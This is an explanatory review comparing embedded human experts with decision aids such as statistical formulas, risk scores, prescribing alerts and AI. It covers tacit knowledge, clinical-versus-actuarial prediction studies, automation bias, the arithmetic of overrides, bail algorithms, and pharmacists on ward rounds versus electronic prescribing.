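# Expert advisers and decision aids: who should inform high-stakes decisions in the field

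## What is being compared: expert advisers, decision aids and the people who decide

Expert advisers and decision aids are two ways of getting specialist knowledge to a person who has to make a dangerous decision under pressure. A commander choosing whether to strike a building may need to know who lives in it. A nurse about to give a drug may need to know how it behaves in a patient with failing kidneys. A worker on a child-protection hotline has a few minutes to judge whether a call warrants a visit. Nobody in these jobs can be a specialist in everything they have to decide. Their organisation can put a specialist beside them, or it can have specialists record their knowledge in advance in a formula, checklist, procedure, alert, risk score or AI system. A decision aid is any such tool that turns knowledge into advice for the person deciding.

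### Three roles and four arrangements

The decision-maker is the person with authority over the choice, who may or may not have expertise in the subject. A senior physician making a diagnosis has both, while a brigade commander deciding what to do about a village has the authority but may know very little about the village. An embedded expert works alongside the team and advises it, usually without command over it, as a pharmacist does when joining doctors on a ward round. People forget the builders of a decision aid because they are absent when anyone uses it. Builders choose the inputs to a risk score and set the level at which an alert sounds, perhaps years before a given case and for thousands of cases at once.

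The meaning of "expert versus machine" changes when we consider who built the machine. A drug alert normally contains pharmacists' knowledge, so comparing it with the pharmacist on the ward is largely a comparison between pharmacists. Those who wrote the alert's general rule in advance had time and data, while the pharmacist on the ward can see this patient now and knows the details of the case.

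A decision-maker can work alone, with an expert, with an aid, or with both, and a study that compares two of these arrangements shows only the difference between those two. A trial of nurses with and without an alert measures how much the alert helps a nurse who has no pharmacist at hand. A hospital that already runs the software needs to know how much a pharmacist would add, which requires comparing nurses who have the alert with nurses who have both the alert and a pharmacist. The separate gains may not add up, because if the alert and the pharmacist catch the same wrong doses, a nurse with both will do barely better than a nurse with one.

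In every arrangement, the decision-maker has to combine sources of uneven quality and decide how far to trust each. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), a chapter from a US expert committee, suggests a rough division of strengths in which computers store past cases accurately and search them for patterns, while people are better at setting priorities, handling unusual situations and understanding social and cultural context. This division is based on the committee's judgement rather than on measurements, and it draws on the old idea that people know things they cannot write down.

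### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can state the rule they use. The argument for keeping experts is that if they cannot state what they know, nobody can put it into a checklist.

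In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) argued that people use the word "tacit" for three different kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but don't, either because they are keeping it secret or because it doesn't occur to them that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, such as the rules of a language or how to ride a bicycle in traffic.

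Collins's best example of the relational kind comes from early work on the TEA laser, a high-voltage pulsed laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down and just above the top electrode. This worked because it kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, but a builder could get it right without understanding inductance. The reason became widely known and was written down only later.

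In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins points out that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what other people will accept. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do the same for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", a qualification Collins insists on.

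*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the dispute over how much expert skill is beyond machines back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued in 1972 that AI built from symbols and rules would fail because skill rests on know-how that rules cannot capture. His argument was strong against hand-written rules, but a machine that learns from examples avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rule. A network trained on labelled scans can learn to pick out tumours even if no radiologist can say exactly how to recognise one.

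Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used a language model to put experts' unstated knowledge into words. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and derived a three-step method for replying to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They then gave novices, who had never tutored maths, one set of guidance or the other, and scored their replies from 0 to 10. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the three-step method and about zero with the guidance drawn from the exchanges. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges did no better than the three-step method, so the further gain came from the examples of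 behaviour.

The result is narrow. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though Cho and colleagues compared its scores with those of experienced tutors. The advantage over the experts' steps was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The interviews seem to have underplayed tone. Still, once the model had written this knowledge down, anyone could read it, so in Collins's terms it is relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody has spelled it out.

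Collective knowledge is harder for language models to acquire. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One physicist praised its text, equations and figures. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and because the style and line of attack were familiar and stale. Physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups that don't include language models. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might reach similar verdicts from the written record, and that models may soon learn from speech too. A model would then still lack access to the right conversations in the right order. That barrier seems to come more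 from limited access than from how models work, and it could shrink.

Human advisers face it too. According to the same paper, Collins spent 45 years among these physicists and still could not fully make their judgements because he had not done an apprenticeship in physics. A specialist who joins an army brigade or a control room brings the collective knowledge of their own community but at first lacks that of the community they are joining.

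### Broken legs, automation bias and alert fatigue

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of when to depart from a decision aid. Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but the professor broke a leg this morning. The formula does not account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the accident should ignore its prediction. A broken-leg case is one in which a person can see a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include.

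Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide, describes a real case in JPT's *Better Decisions*, a column for oil and gas engineers. An operator in the plant radioed the control room that a pump sounded as if it were "pumping marbles". Both operators recognised cavitation, gas forming at the pump's inlet, which usually means that the vessel feeding the pump is running low. Two level transmitters and a gauge all showed a normal level. The control-room operator disbelieved all three and raised the level, and the noise stopped. A closed valve had cut off the gauge and one transmitter, and the other transmitter had failed. Klein concludes that nobody can reduce this sort of expertise to a set of rules. The story shows what a person can add, but it is a single case, picked because the operator was right, and there is no count of operators who disbelieved instruments that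 were working.

People can also rely too much on decision aids. Automation bias is following an aid's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, calls this a commission error and distinguishes it from an omission error, in which people miss a problem because the aid gave no warning. Skitka had 80 students carry out simple flight tasks on a computer, half of them with an automated monitor that prompted them to act. Those students were told that the monitor could err but the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the monitor gave no prompt on six and a wrong directive on another six. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, despite having accurate gauges in front of them. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor. Yet they underestimated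 the monitor's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

The students with the monitor still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If Skitka had connected the monitor directly to the controls, it would have produced 88 correct responses without a student. Person and aid together therefore barely beat the aid alone, although a student who followed the monitor when it worked and the gauges when it did not would have come close to 100. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an aid together do better than either would alone, a result these students mostly failed to achieve.

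Professionals do somewhat better than these undergraduates did in the laboratory. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment gave ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, then wrong ones in 12 of the 40 test cases. The figures therefore show how strongly wrong suggestions can mislead readers, but give little indication of how often a real product would do so.

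Alert fatigue is ignoring warnings because most earlier ones were false or useless. The National Research Council imagines guards around a building complex whose camera software often mistakes dogs for people. In its example, the guards respond sensibly by limiting what the software may do without them. A tired guard might instead start ignoring the alarms. If dogs cause 98 of every 100 alarms, a guard who ignores them all will be right 98 times and miss an intruder the other two.

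### When an override pays

An override is a decision that departs from the aid's advice. Many organisations keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, what an automated system proposes. They hope this person will catch the system's errors, and whether that happens can be checked by counting the errors caught and missed.

Suppose a decision aid alone would be right in 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the person using it overrides 100 of its answers. Because each case has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If the aid was wrong in 60 of the overridden cases, the person corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, so the number of right answers rises to 870. If it was wrong in only 30, the person corrects 30 errors and introduces 70, so the number falls to 810.

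More generally, if $w$ of $n$ overridden answers were wrong, the total changes by

$$w - (n - w) = 2w - n,$$

which is positive only when $w > n/2$. With equal costs, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden answers were wrong.

This test is hard to pass. The aid in the example errs in 15% of cases, so a person who chose the 100 overrides at random would catch about 15 errors and reduce the total to 780. The person who caught 30 did twice as well as chance and still made the results worse. The test gets harder as the aid improves. If the aid is right 950 times in 1,000, there are only 50 errors to find, and 100 overrides can at best break even. Where there are more than two possible answers, as in diagnosis, a person can also correctly reject the aid's answer but replace it with another wrong one. If those replacements are right half the time, two-thirds of the overridden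 answers must have been wrong for overriding to break even.

Errors seldom cost the same, though. Let a false alarm cost $F$ and a miss cost $M$, and let $p$ be the share of overridden answers that were wrong. Changing the aid's "no" to "yes" saves $M$ when the aid was wrong and costs $F$ when it was right, so it pays when $pM > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

When a person changes a "yes" to "no", $F$ and $M$ swap places and the threshold becomes $M/(F+M)$. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half in both directions. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the person needs to be right more than one time in ten when changing a "no" to "yes", and more than nine times in ten when changing a "yes" to "no".

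If one miss on the hotline is as bad as nine false alarms, a worker can improve the outcome while making fewer correct decisions. One worker turns 100 of the aid's "no visit" answers into visits, and 30 of them prove necessary. Correct decisions fall from 850 to 810, but the worker has prevented 30 misses, which are as bad as 270 false alarms, and added only 70 wasted trips. Another worker cancels 100 visits and is right about 60. Correct decisions rise from 850 to 870, but the 40 misses are as bad as 360 false alarms, and the worker has prevented only 60. By the same reasoning, the guard who ignores alarms, 98% of which are set off by dogs, is making the better choice only if missing an intruder is less bad than 49 wasted walks to the fence.

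All of these calculations require knowing which of the overridden answers were wrong, which is often hard to find out in the field. When a hotline worker cancels a visit, nobody goes to the house, so nobody may ever learn whether the aid was right. An override rate alone, high or low, is not enough to tell whether the people are adding anything.

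## Seventy years of contests between expert judgement and statistical formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of early contests between experts and formulas that helped to inspire many more. He compared two ways of combining the same data about a person, a narrower question than whether experts are any good. Grove and Meehl describe both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the interview notes, life history and test results, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, the same data go into an equation or another fixed procedure. A clinician may have written the interview notes in both cases, so the methods differ only in how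 the data are combined.

A fair contest needs past cases whose outcomes the researchers know but the experts don't. The experts and the formula predict the same cases from the same information, and the researchers compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes. Researchers must also test the formula on cases that weren't used to build it, because weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance patterns in that group.

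Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert predictions with statistical formulas, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, who predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, which should have favoured the clinicians, yet the formulas were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians forgetting base rates. If only one patient in 50 becomes violent, most patients who seem worrying in an interview still won't, but clinicians can easily forget this when discussing one person.

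### The count over 136 studies

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the largest tally, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. They excluded other predictions, such as those about horse races and the weather, and most of the studies came from clinical psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how Grove and colleagues ran the analysis.

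Some of the formulas' widest margins over experts were in predicting throat infections, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric stays. Almost half the studies were ties, however, and the value of a formula that only equals the experts depends on how much labour it saves. It can save a great deal for a college sorting thousands of applications, but much less for a hospital that needs a doctor at the bedside anyway. The selection rule also matters because it excluded weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right and so have unusually good chances to learn.

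### Why simple formulas win

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the formulas' success hardly depends on precise weights. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated some years after admission. The task was to predict those ratings from each student's entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. Dawes measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they match the ratings perfectly.

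The admissions committee's own judgements correlated .19 with the later ratings. Predictions from regression, a method that finds the weights that best fit past cases, correlated .54 for the students used to fit it and .38 for others. Dawes also put the three facts on a common scale and added them up, and the sum correlated .48 with the ratings.

The committee's score deserves some doubt, since comparable committee judgements existed for only 23 of the students. The applicants whom the committee liked least also never enrolled, so nobody could count its successes in turning away weak ones. The pattern recurs in the other studies that Dawes collected, though, as these correlations show:

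| Task | Experts or other judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
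| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

In the oddest formulas, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan chose the size of each predictor's weight at random. They fixed only its direction, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. These formulas still did at least as well as the human judges on average.

A little algebra explains why adding works. Take $M$ predictors on a common scale, where predictor $i$ has a correlation of $r_i$ with the outcome and the predictors have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another. Their sum then correlates with the outcome at

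$$\frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\bar r}}.$$

If three standardized predictors each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with one another, their equally weighted sum correlates $0.9/\sqrt{4.2}$, or about .44, with the outcome, because their separate errors partly cancel. Changing the weights alters the result less than one might expect. Even if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at .80.

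Dawes adds that regression needs about 15 or 20 past cases per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. An emergency service with five warning signs and records of 40 comparable incidents has only eight cases per sign, so it would probably make better predictions by just counting the signs.

The other advantage of formulas is consistency. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured it using the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had ranked 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic based on 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg ran a regression for each psychologist to find the weights that best reproduced that person's ratings. The resulting models contained no information about the patients' real diagnoses, only the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated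 .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on.

Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy, $r_a$, into two parts:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, $G$ is how closely the judge's own weighted sum agrees with the best one, and $R_s$ is how closely the judge follows their own sum. $C$ measures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. The model of the judge always applies the same weights, so its accuracy is $G R_e$.

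For the typical psychologist, $G$ was .68 and $R_e$ was .46, which gives the model an accuracy of .31. Multiplying by an $R_s$ of .77 brings this down to .24, so straying from the usual weights lowered accuracy by about .07. Insight beyond the weights, with $C$ at .08, added about .05. The psychologists did notice things that their models left out, but this didn't quite make up for their inconsistency.

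Averaging several experts' judgements can also reduce inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the averages scored .35, compared with .33 for a model of those averages. Averaging helps because different people's errors partly cancel out, but few teams in the field can spare 29 psychologists.

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, which undercuts the idea that such models capture an expert's wisdom. The experts' weights seem to have added little beyond the right sign, positive or negative, for each variable. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

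### Fireground commanders and recognition-primed decisions

Klein, who told the story of the pump that sounded full of marbles, came to the subject by studying people who seldom have time to calculate. In 1986 Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at the scene of a fire. The researchers expected commanders under pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but the commanders usually came up with only one.

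Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which he and Kahneman describe as follows. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind, using patterns learned over ten years or more of fighting fires and talking about them. The pattern brings a plausible action to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out in this building to see where it would go wrong. If nothing goes wrong, the commander gives the order. If there is a flaw, the commander tries to adjust the plan. If that fails, the commander imagines the next most plausible action in the same way, and stops at the first one that will work.

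This differs from the textbook method of listing every option and scoring each against the same criteria. In JPT, Klein argues that people don't decide that way and that no evidence shows they do better when told to. The pump operator immediately thought of a cavitating pump and its remedy, without drawing up a list of options.

Researchers have since found the same process in military command and on offshore oil installations. They have established how experienced people decide, but not how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by reputation. A fire captain, for example, counts as an expert if colleagues say that the fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. Researchers in Meehl's tradition ask whether the expert makes the best possible use of the available information, a much harder standard. As Kahneman and Klein point out, experienced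 clinicians can easily beat novices and still lose to a formula, so the two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to.

Klein also warns in JPT that replacing judgement with ever more rules and procedures gives people fewer chances to become expert. Klein gives no measurements, and a contest on past cases cannot settle the question. If the warning is right, an aid could outperform experts in every contest in its first year and still, ten years later, leave an organisation with nobody who can recognise a failing pump by its sound.

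### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for research on errors of judgement, had started from the opposite experience. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure of how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he continued to feel sure of his judgements.

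Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but after several years of working through their differences they agreed on most of what mattered. They accept that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning things a person can notice that have a stable connection with what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence doesn't show that these conditions are met, because a skilled hunch and a lucky guess feel the same to the person making them.

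Nurses in neonatal intensive care pass this test when they judge whether a baby is developing an infection. A sick baby's body gives early signs, and nurses see many babies. Blood tests and the baby's condition soon show whether they were right. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but when asked about particular babies, they described a set of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs in adults. This expertise is a reason to keep experienced nurses on the ward, and Crandall and another colleague later turned the cues into training for new nurses.

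Traders who pick individual shares fail the test. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. This leaves traders very little to learn, even over a long career. Some will still do well by chance and may mistake their luck for skill.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

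The conditions apply to tasks, so the same person may meet them in one task and not in another. A fire commander with excellent judgement about house fires may have no relevant experience of a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as an environment where outcomes are uncertain but better moves still improve the odds. That satisfies only one of the conditions. An officer may see few battles, and an adviser on a short posting may leave before the results of the advice are clear.

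A formula works only if its builders know which variables matter, can measure the outcome reliably and have a body of similar cases, and if conditions stay stable enough for old cases to remain a guide. When these requirements are met and the cues are weak, as in predicting which borrowers will default, formulas do better than experts because they use the cues consistently. They also do better where nearly everything is predictable, as with airport trains, because people's attention lapses. Both experts and formulas can fail in a novel emergency, because a commander has no stored pattern that fits it and there are no past cases from which to build a formula.

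### What the contests leave out

In contests like Meehl's, somebody has already decided what to predict, chosen the inputs and recorded them. An expert in the field does much of that work. Dawes, who was sceptical of expert intuition, thought that people were good at this part and that a linear formula could not replace them in deciding what to look for.

In a study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, doctors picked out the relevant features of biopsies but combined them poorly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated its overall severity. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings barely predicted how long they lived. But a regression on the features that the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

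Choosing the question can matter even more. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil-liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over which bullet was better. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. They wanted it to stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points only. With the points weighted equally, the bullet with the best ratings stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. The formula was trivial, and the useful step was to stop asking ballistics experts a question about public policy. Dawes reports no count of injuries afterwards, so the only evidence for the choice is the parties'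 agreement and the experts' ratings.

AI has since taken over some of the work that Dawes reserved for people. Networks trained on labelled scans, and the language model in Cho and colleagues' tutoring study, learned from examples what to look for, which weakens the argument that an expert must specify it. But these systems don't decide what a police bullet is for, and someone still has to order the scan.

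The conditions of a contest can also make people look more accurate than they would be in practice. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Under similar conditions, they also found almost no difference. But algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Courts do not provide such immediate feedback. Algorithms were also more accurate when both sides had more information about each defendant, which suggests that extra information alone would not let people catch up.

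### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Comparing expert judgement with a formula requires known outcomes, but in the field the decision itself often determines which outcomes anyone can know. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a past case. The standard example is bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial. The court learns whether released defendants miss a hearing or are arrested for a new crime, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

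Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants. A formula would also release 700, but 100 of them are people whom the judges jailed. To score the formula, a researcher needs to know how those 100 would have behaved if released. Estimating this from released defendants of the same age with the same charge and record can make the formula seem better than it is. A judge may have jailed someone for making threats in the courtroom, which no database contains, and the jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than the released defendants they are compared with.

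Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of people, but some judges are more lenient than others. The additional defendants whom a lenient judge releases resemble some of those whom a strict judge jails, so their behaviour helps show how those jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in their 2018 bail study. In one of their simulations, letting an algorithm choose whom to release cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Judges might object that they care about more than the average risk of crime, such as violence in particular or racial fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to address that objection separately.

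The judges in that comparison worked without the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, since a lenient judge will have more missed hearings and arrests even if they are no worse at identifying risky defendants. They estimated the outcomes they could not observe by extrapolating from the records of judges with different degrees of leniency. The results depend on that extrapolation, though several ways of doing it gave similar answers.

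On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, so a special concern with violence among the judges doesn't explain them.

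The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so they probably did better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

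Both groups had similar years of experience, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions in a job where judges never receive half the feedback on their decisions. A court that wanted to give its best judges more discretion could not identify them by seniority. It would have to track what happened after judges' overrides, and even then it could only estimate what the people they jailed would have done if released.

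## Pharmacists on ward rounds and automated prescribing alerts

Some hospitals have tried to reduce prescribing errors by putting a pharmacist on the ward round, and others by adding warnings to the software doctors use to order drugs. Hospitals can usually find out whether a bad prescription hurt someone, whereas a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Prescribing offers the closest available thing to a direct comparison between an embedded expert and a decision aid.

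### How a prescription comes to do harm

A patient in intensive care, for example, has failing kidneys. On the morning round, the team agrees to start an antibiotic, and a junior doctor who hasn't seen the latest kidney test orders the usual dose. A pharmacist in the dispensary approves the order because the dose is normal for most adults, and a nurse gives it. The kidneys clear the drug too slowly, so it builds up over several days and injures the patient.

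Researchers call an injury from a drug an adverse drug event and count it as preventable if an error caused it. According to *A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting*, 56% of the errors behind preventable adverse drug events occur when a doctor orders the drug, 34% when someone gives it to the patient, and the other 10% when someone copies out the order or dispenses the drug.

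A pharmacist on the round hears the plan while the team is still discussing it, and can ask about the patient's kidney function before anyone has chosen a dose. An alert interrupts the doctor only after they have typed the order, when they have already decided and may have several more orders to enter. But software can check every order at any hour, including when the pharmacist is off duty.

### A pharmacist in the intensive care unit

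Leape and colleagues (1999), in *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, tested the first remedy at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A senior pharmacist joined the rounds of a medical intensive care unit, stayed in the unit all morning to answer questions, and was on call for the rest of the day. The researchers searched the records of 75 randomly chosen patients from 1993, before the change, and 75 from 1994–95, after it. They did the same for patients in a coronary care unit that had no pharmacist on its rounds.

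Preventable injuries from ordering errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). In the coronary unit the rate rose from 10.9 to 12.4, so a general improvement across the hospital can't explain the fall. Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 suggestions about drug orders. The pharmacist also found 12 faults in how the pharmacy worked, which nobody had asked about and no alert would have been designed to detect.

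Leape and colleagues studied one unit and, in effect, one pharmacist, and they thought the result depended partly on personality and on a team willing to listen. The benefit does not seem to be limited to American hospitals, though. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, also reported fewer prescribing errors and less harm, in a country where pharmacists had no established place on intensive care teams.

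*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* helps separate the benefit of a pharmacist's knowledge from the benefit of having the pharmacist on the ward round. It describes a surgical intensive care unit that introduced the two in stages. There were about 14 prescribing errors per 100 monitored drugs without a pharmacist, 5.1 when a pharmacist reviewed patients' medication, and 3.3 when the pharmacist also joined the weekday rounds. Errors had already been declining during the review stage as the doctors learned from the corrections, so the rounds may account for only part of the last drop. Most of the gain came from having someone competent check the drugs, a task that software might take over.

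Doctors seem to accept pharmacists' advice more readily when it is given in person. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a review of efforts to move patients from drips to tablets, includes a Taiwanese hospital where doctors followed 65% of pharmacists' recommendations when these were written, and 89% once pharmacists joined the rounds and made their case in person.

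### Computerised ordering

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, studied six units, two of them intensive care, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where doctors began typing their orders into a computer. Serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. The researchers counted an error as serious if it injured a patient or could have done so.

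That total combines near misses, which are errors that reached patients without hurting them, and preventable injuries. Near misses fell by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98, while preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a change small enough to be due to chance. Near misses therefore accounted for about six-sevenths of the improvement.

The pharmacist's 66% reduction can't be ranked against the software's 55%, because the first figure covers only injuries and the second also includes near misses. Comparing injuries alone, 66% against 17%, makes the pharmacist look better than is fair. Leape and colleagues counted only injuries from ordering errors, in a unit where patients were very sick and took many drugs. Bates and colleagues counted injuries from errors at every stage, including a nurse giving the wrong drug, and most of their units were general wards. Their starting injury rate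 was less than half as high, so there were fewer injuries to prevent, and more of those came from errors that an ordering system could not prevent.

Bates and colleagues directly tested adding people to software. They randomly chose half the units to receive the computer system together with a team programme, which included a new role for pharmacists. The programme did not reduce serious errors any further. This result is consistent with pharmacists and software catching the same mistakes, but the pharmacists' new role was only one part of the programme, so the result doesn't show whether a pharmacist on the round would have helped.

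Commercial systems have since shown a similar pattern. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* reports a 44% fall in serious errors per admission on wards that installed them, with no significant change on control wards. Serious procedural errors, such as unclear or incomplete orders, fell from 81 in 1,053 admissions to 3 in 629. Serious clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. Software can prevent procedural errors by rejecting an order that lacks a dose. To prevent a clinical error, such as the wrong drug or dose for a patient with failing kidneys, it needs a rule about kidney function, a recent test result and a doctor who reads the warning.

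### Why doctors override the alerts

Doctors usually override automated prescribing alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. An earlier review of 17 papers, summarised by the National Academy of Medicine in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, gives almost the same range, 49% to 96%, and attributes the overrides to low specificity, unclear wording and needless interruptions.

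Doctors mostly give ordinary reasons for overriding alerts, such as that they plan to monitor the patient or that the patient has taken the same combination for years without trouble. A rule triggered by two drug names takes neither fact into account. Alert fatigue accounts for the other overrides. Changing the software can make the problem worse. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found that a commercial system produced many more alerts, and more overrides, than the hospital's older one.

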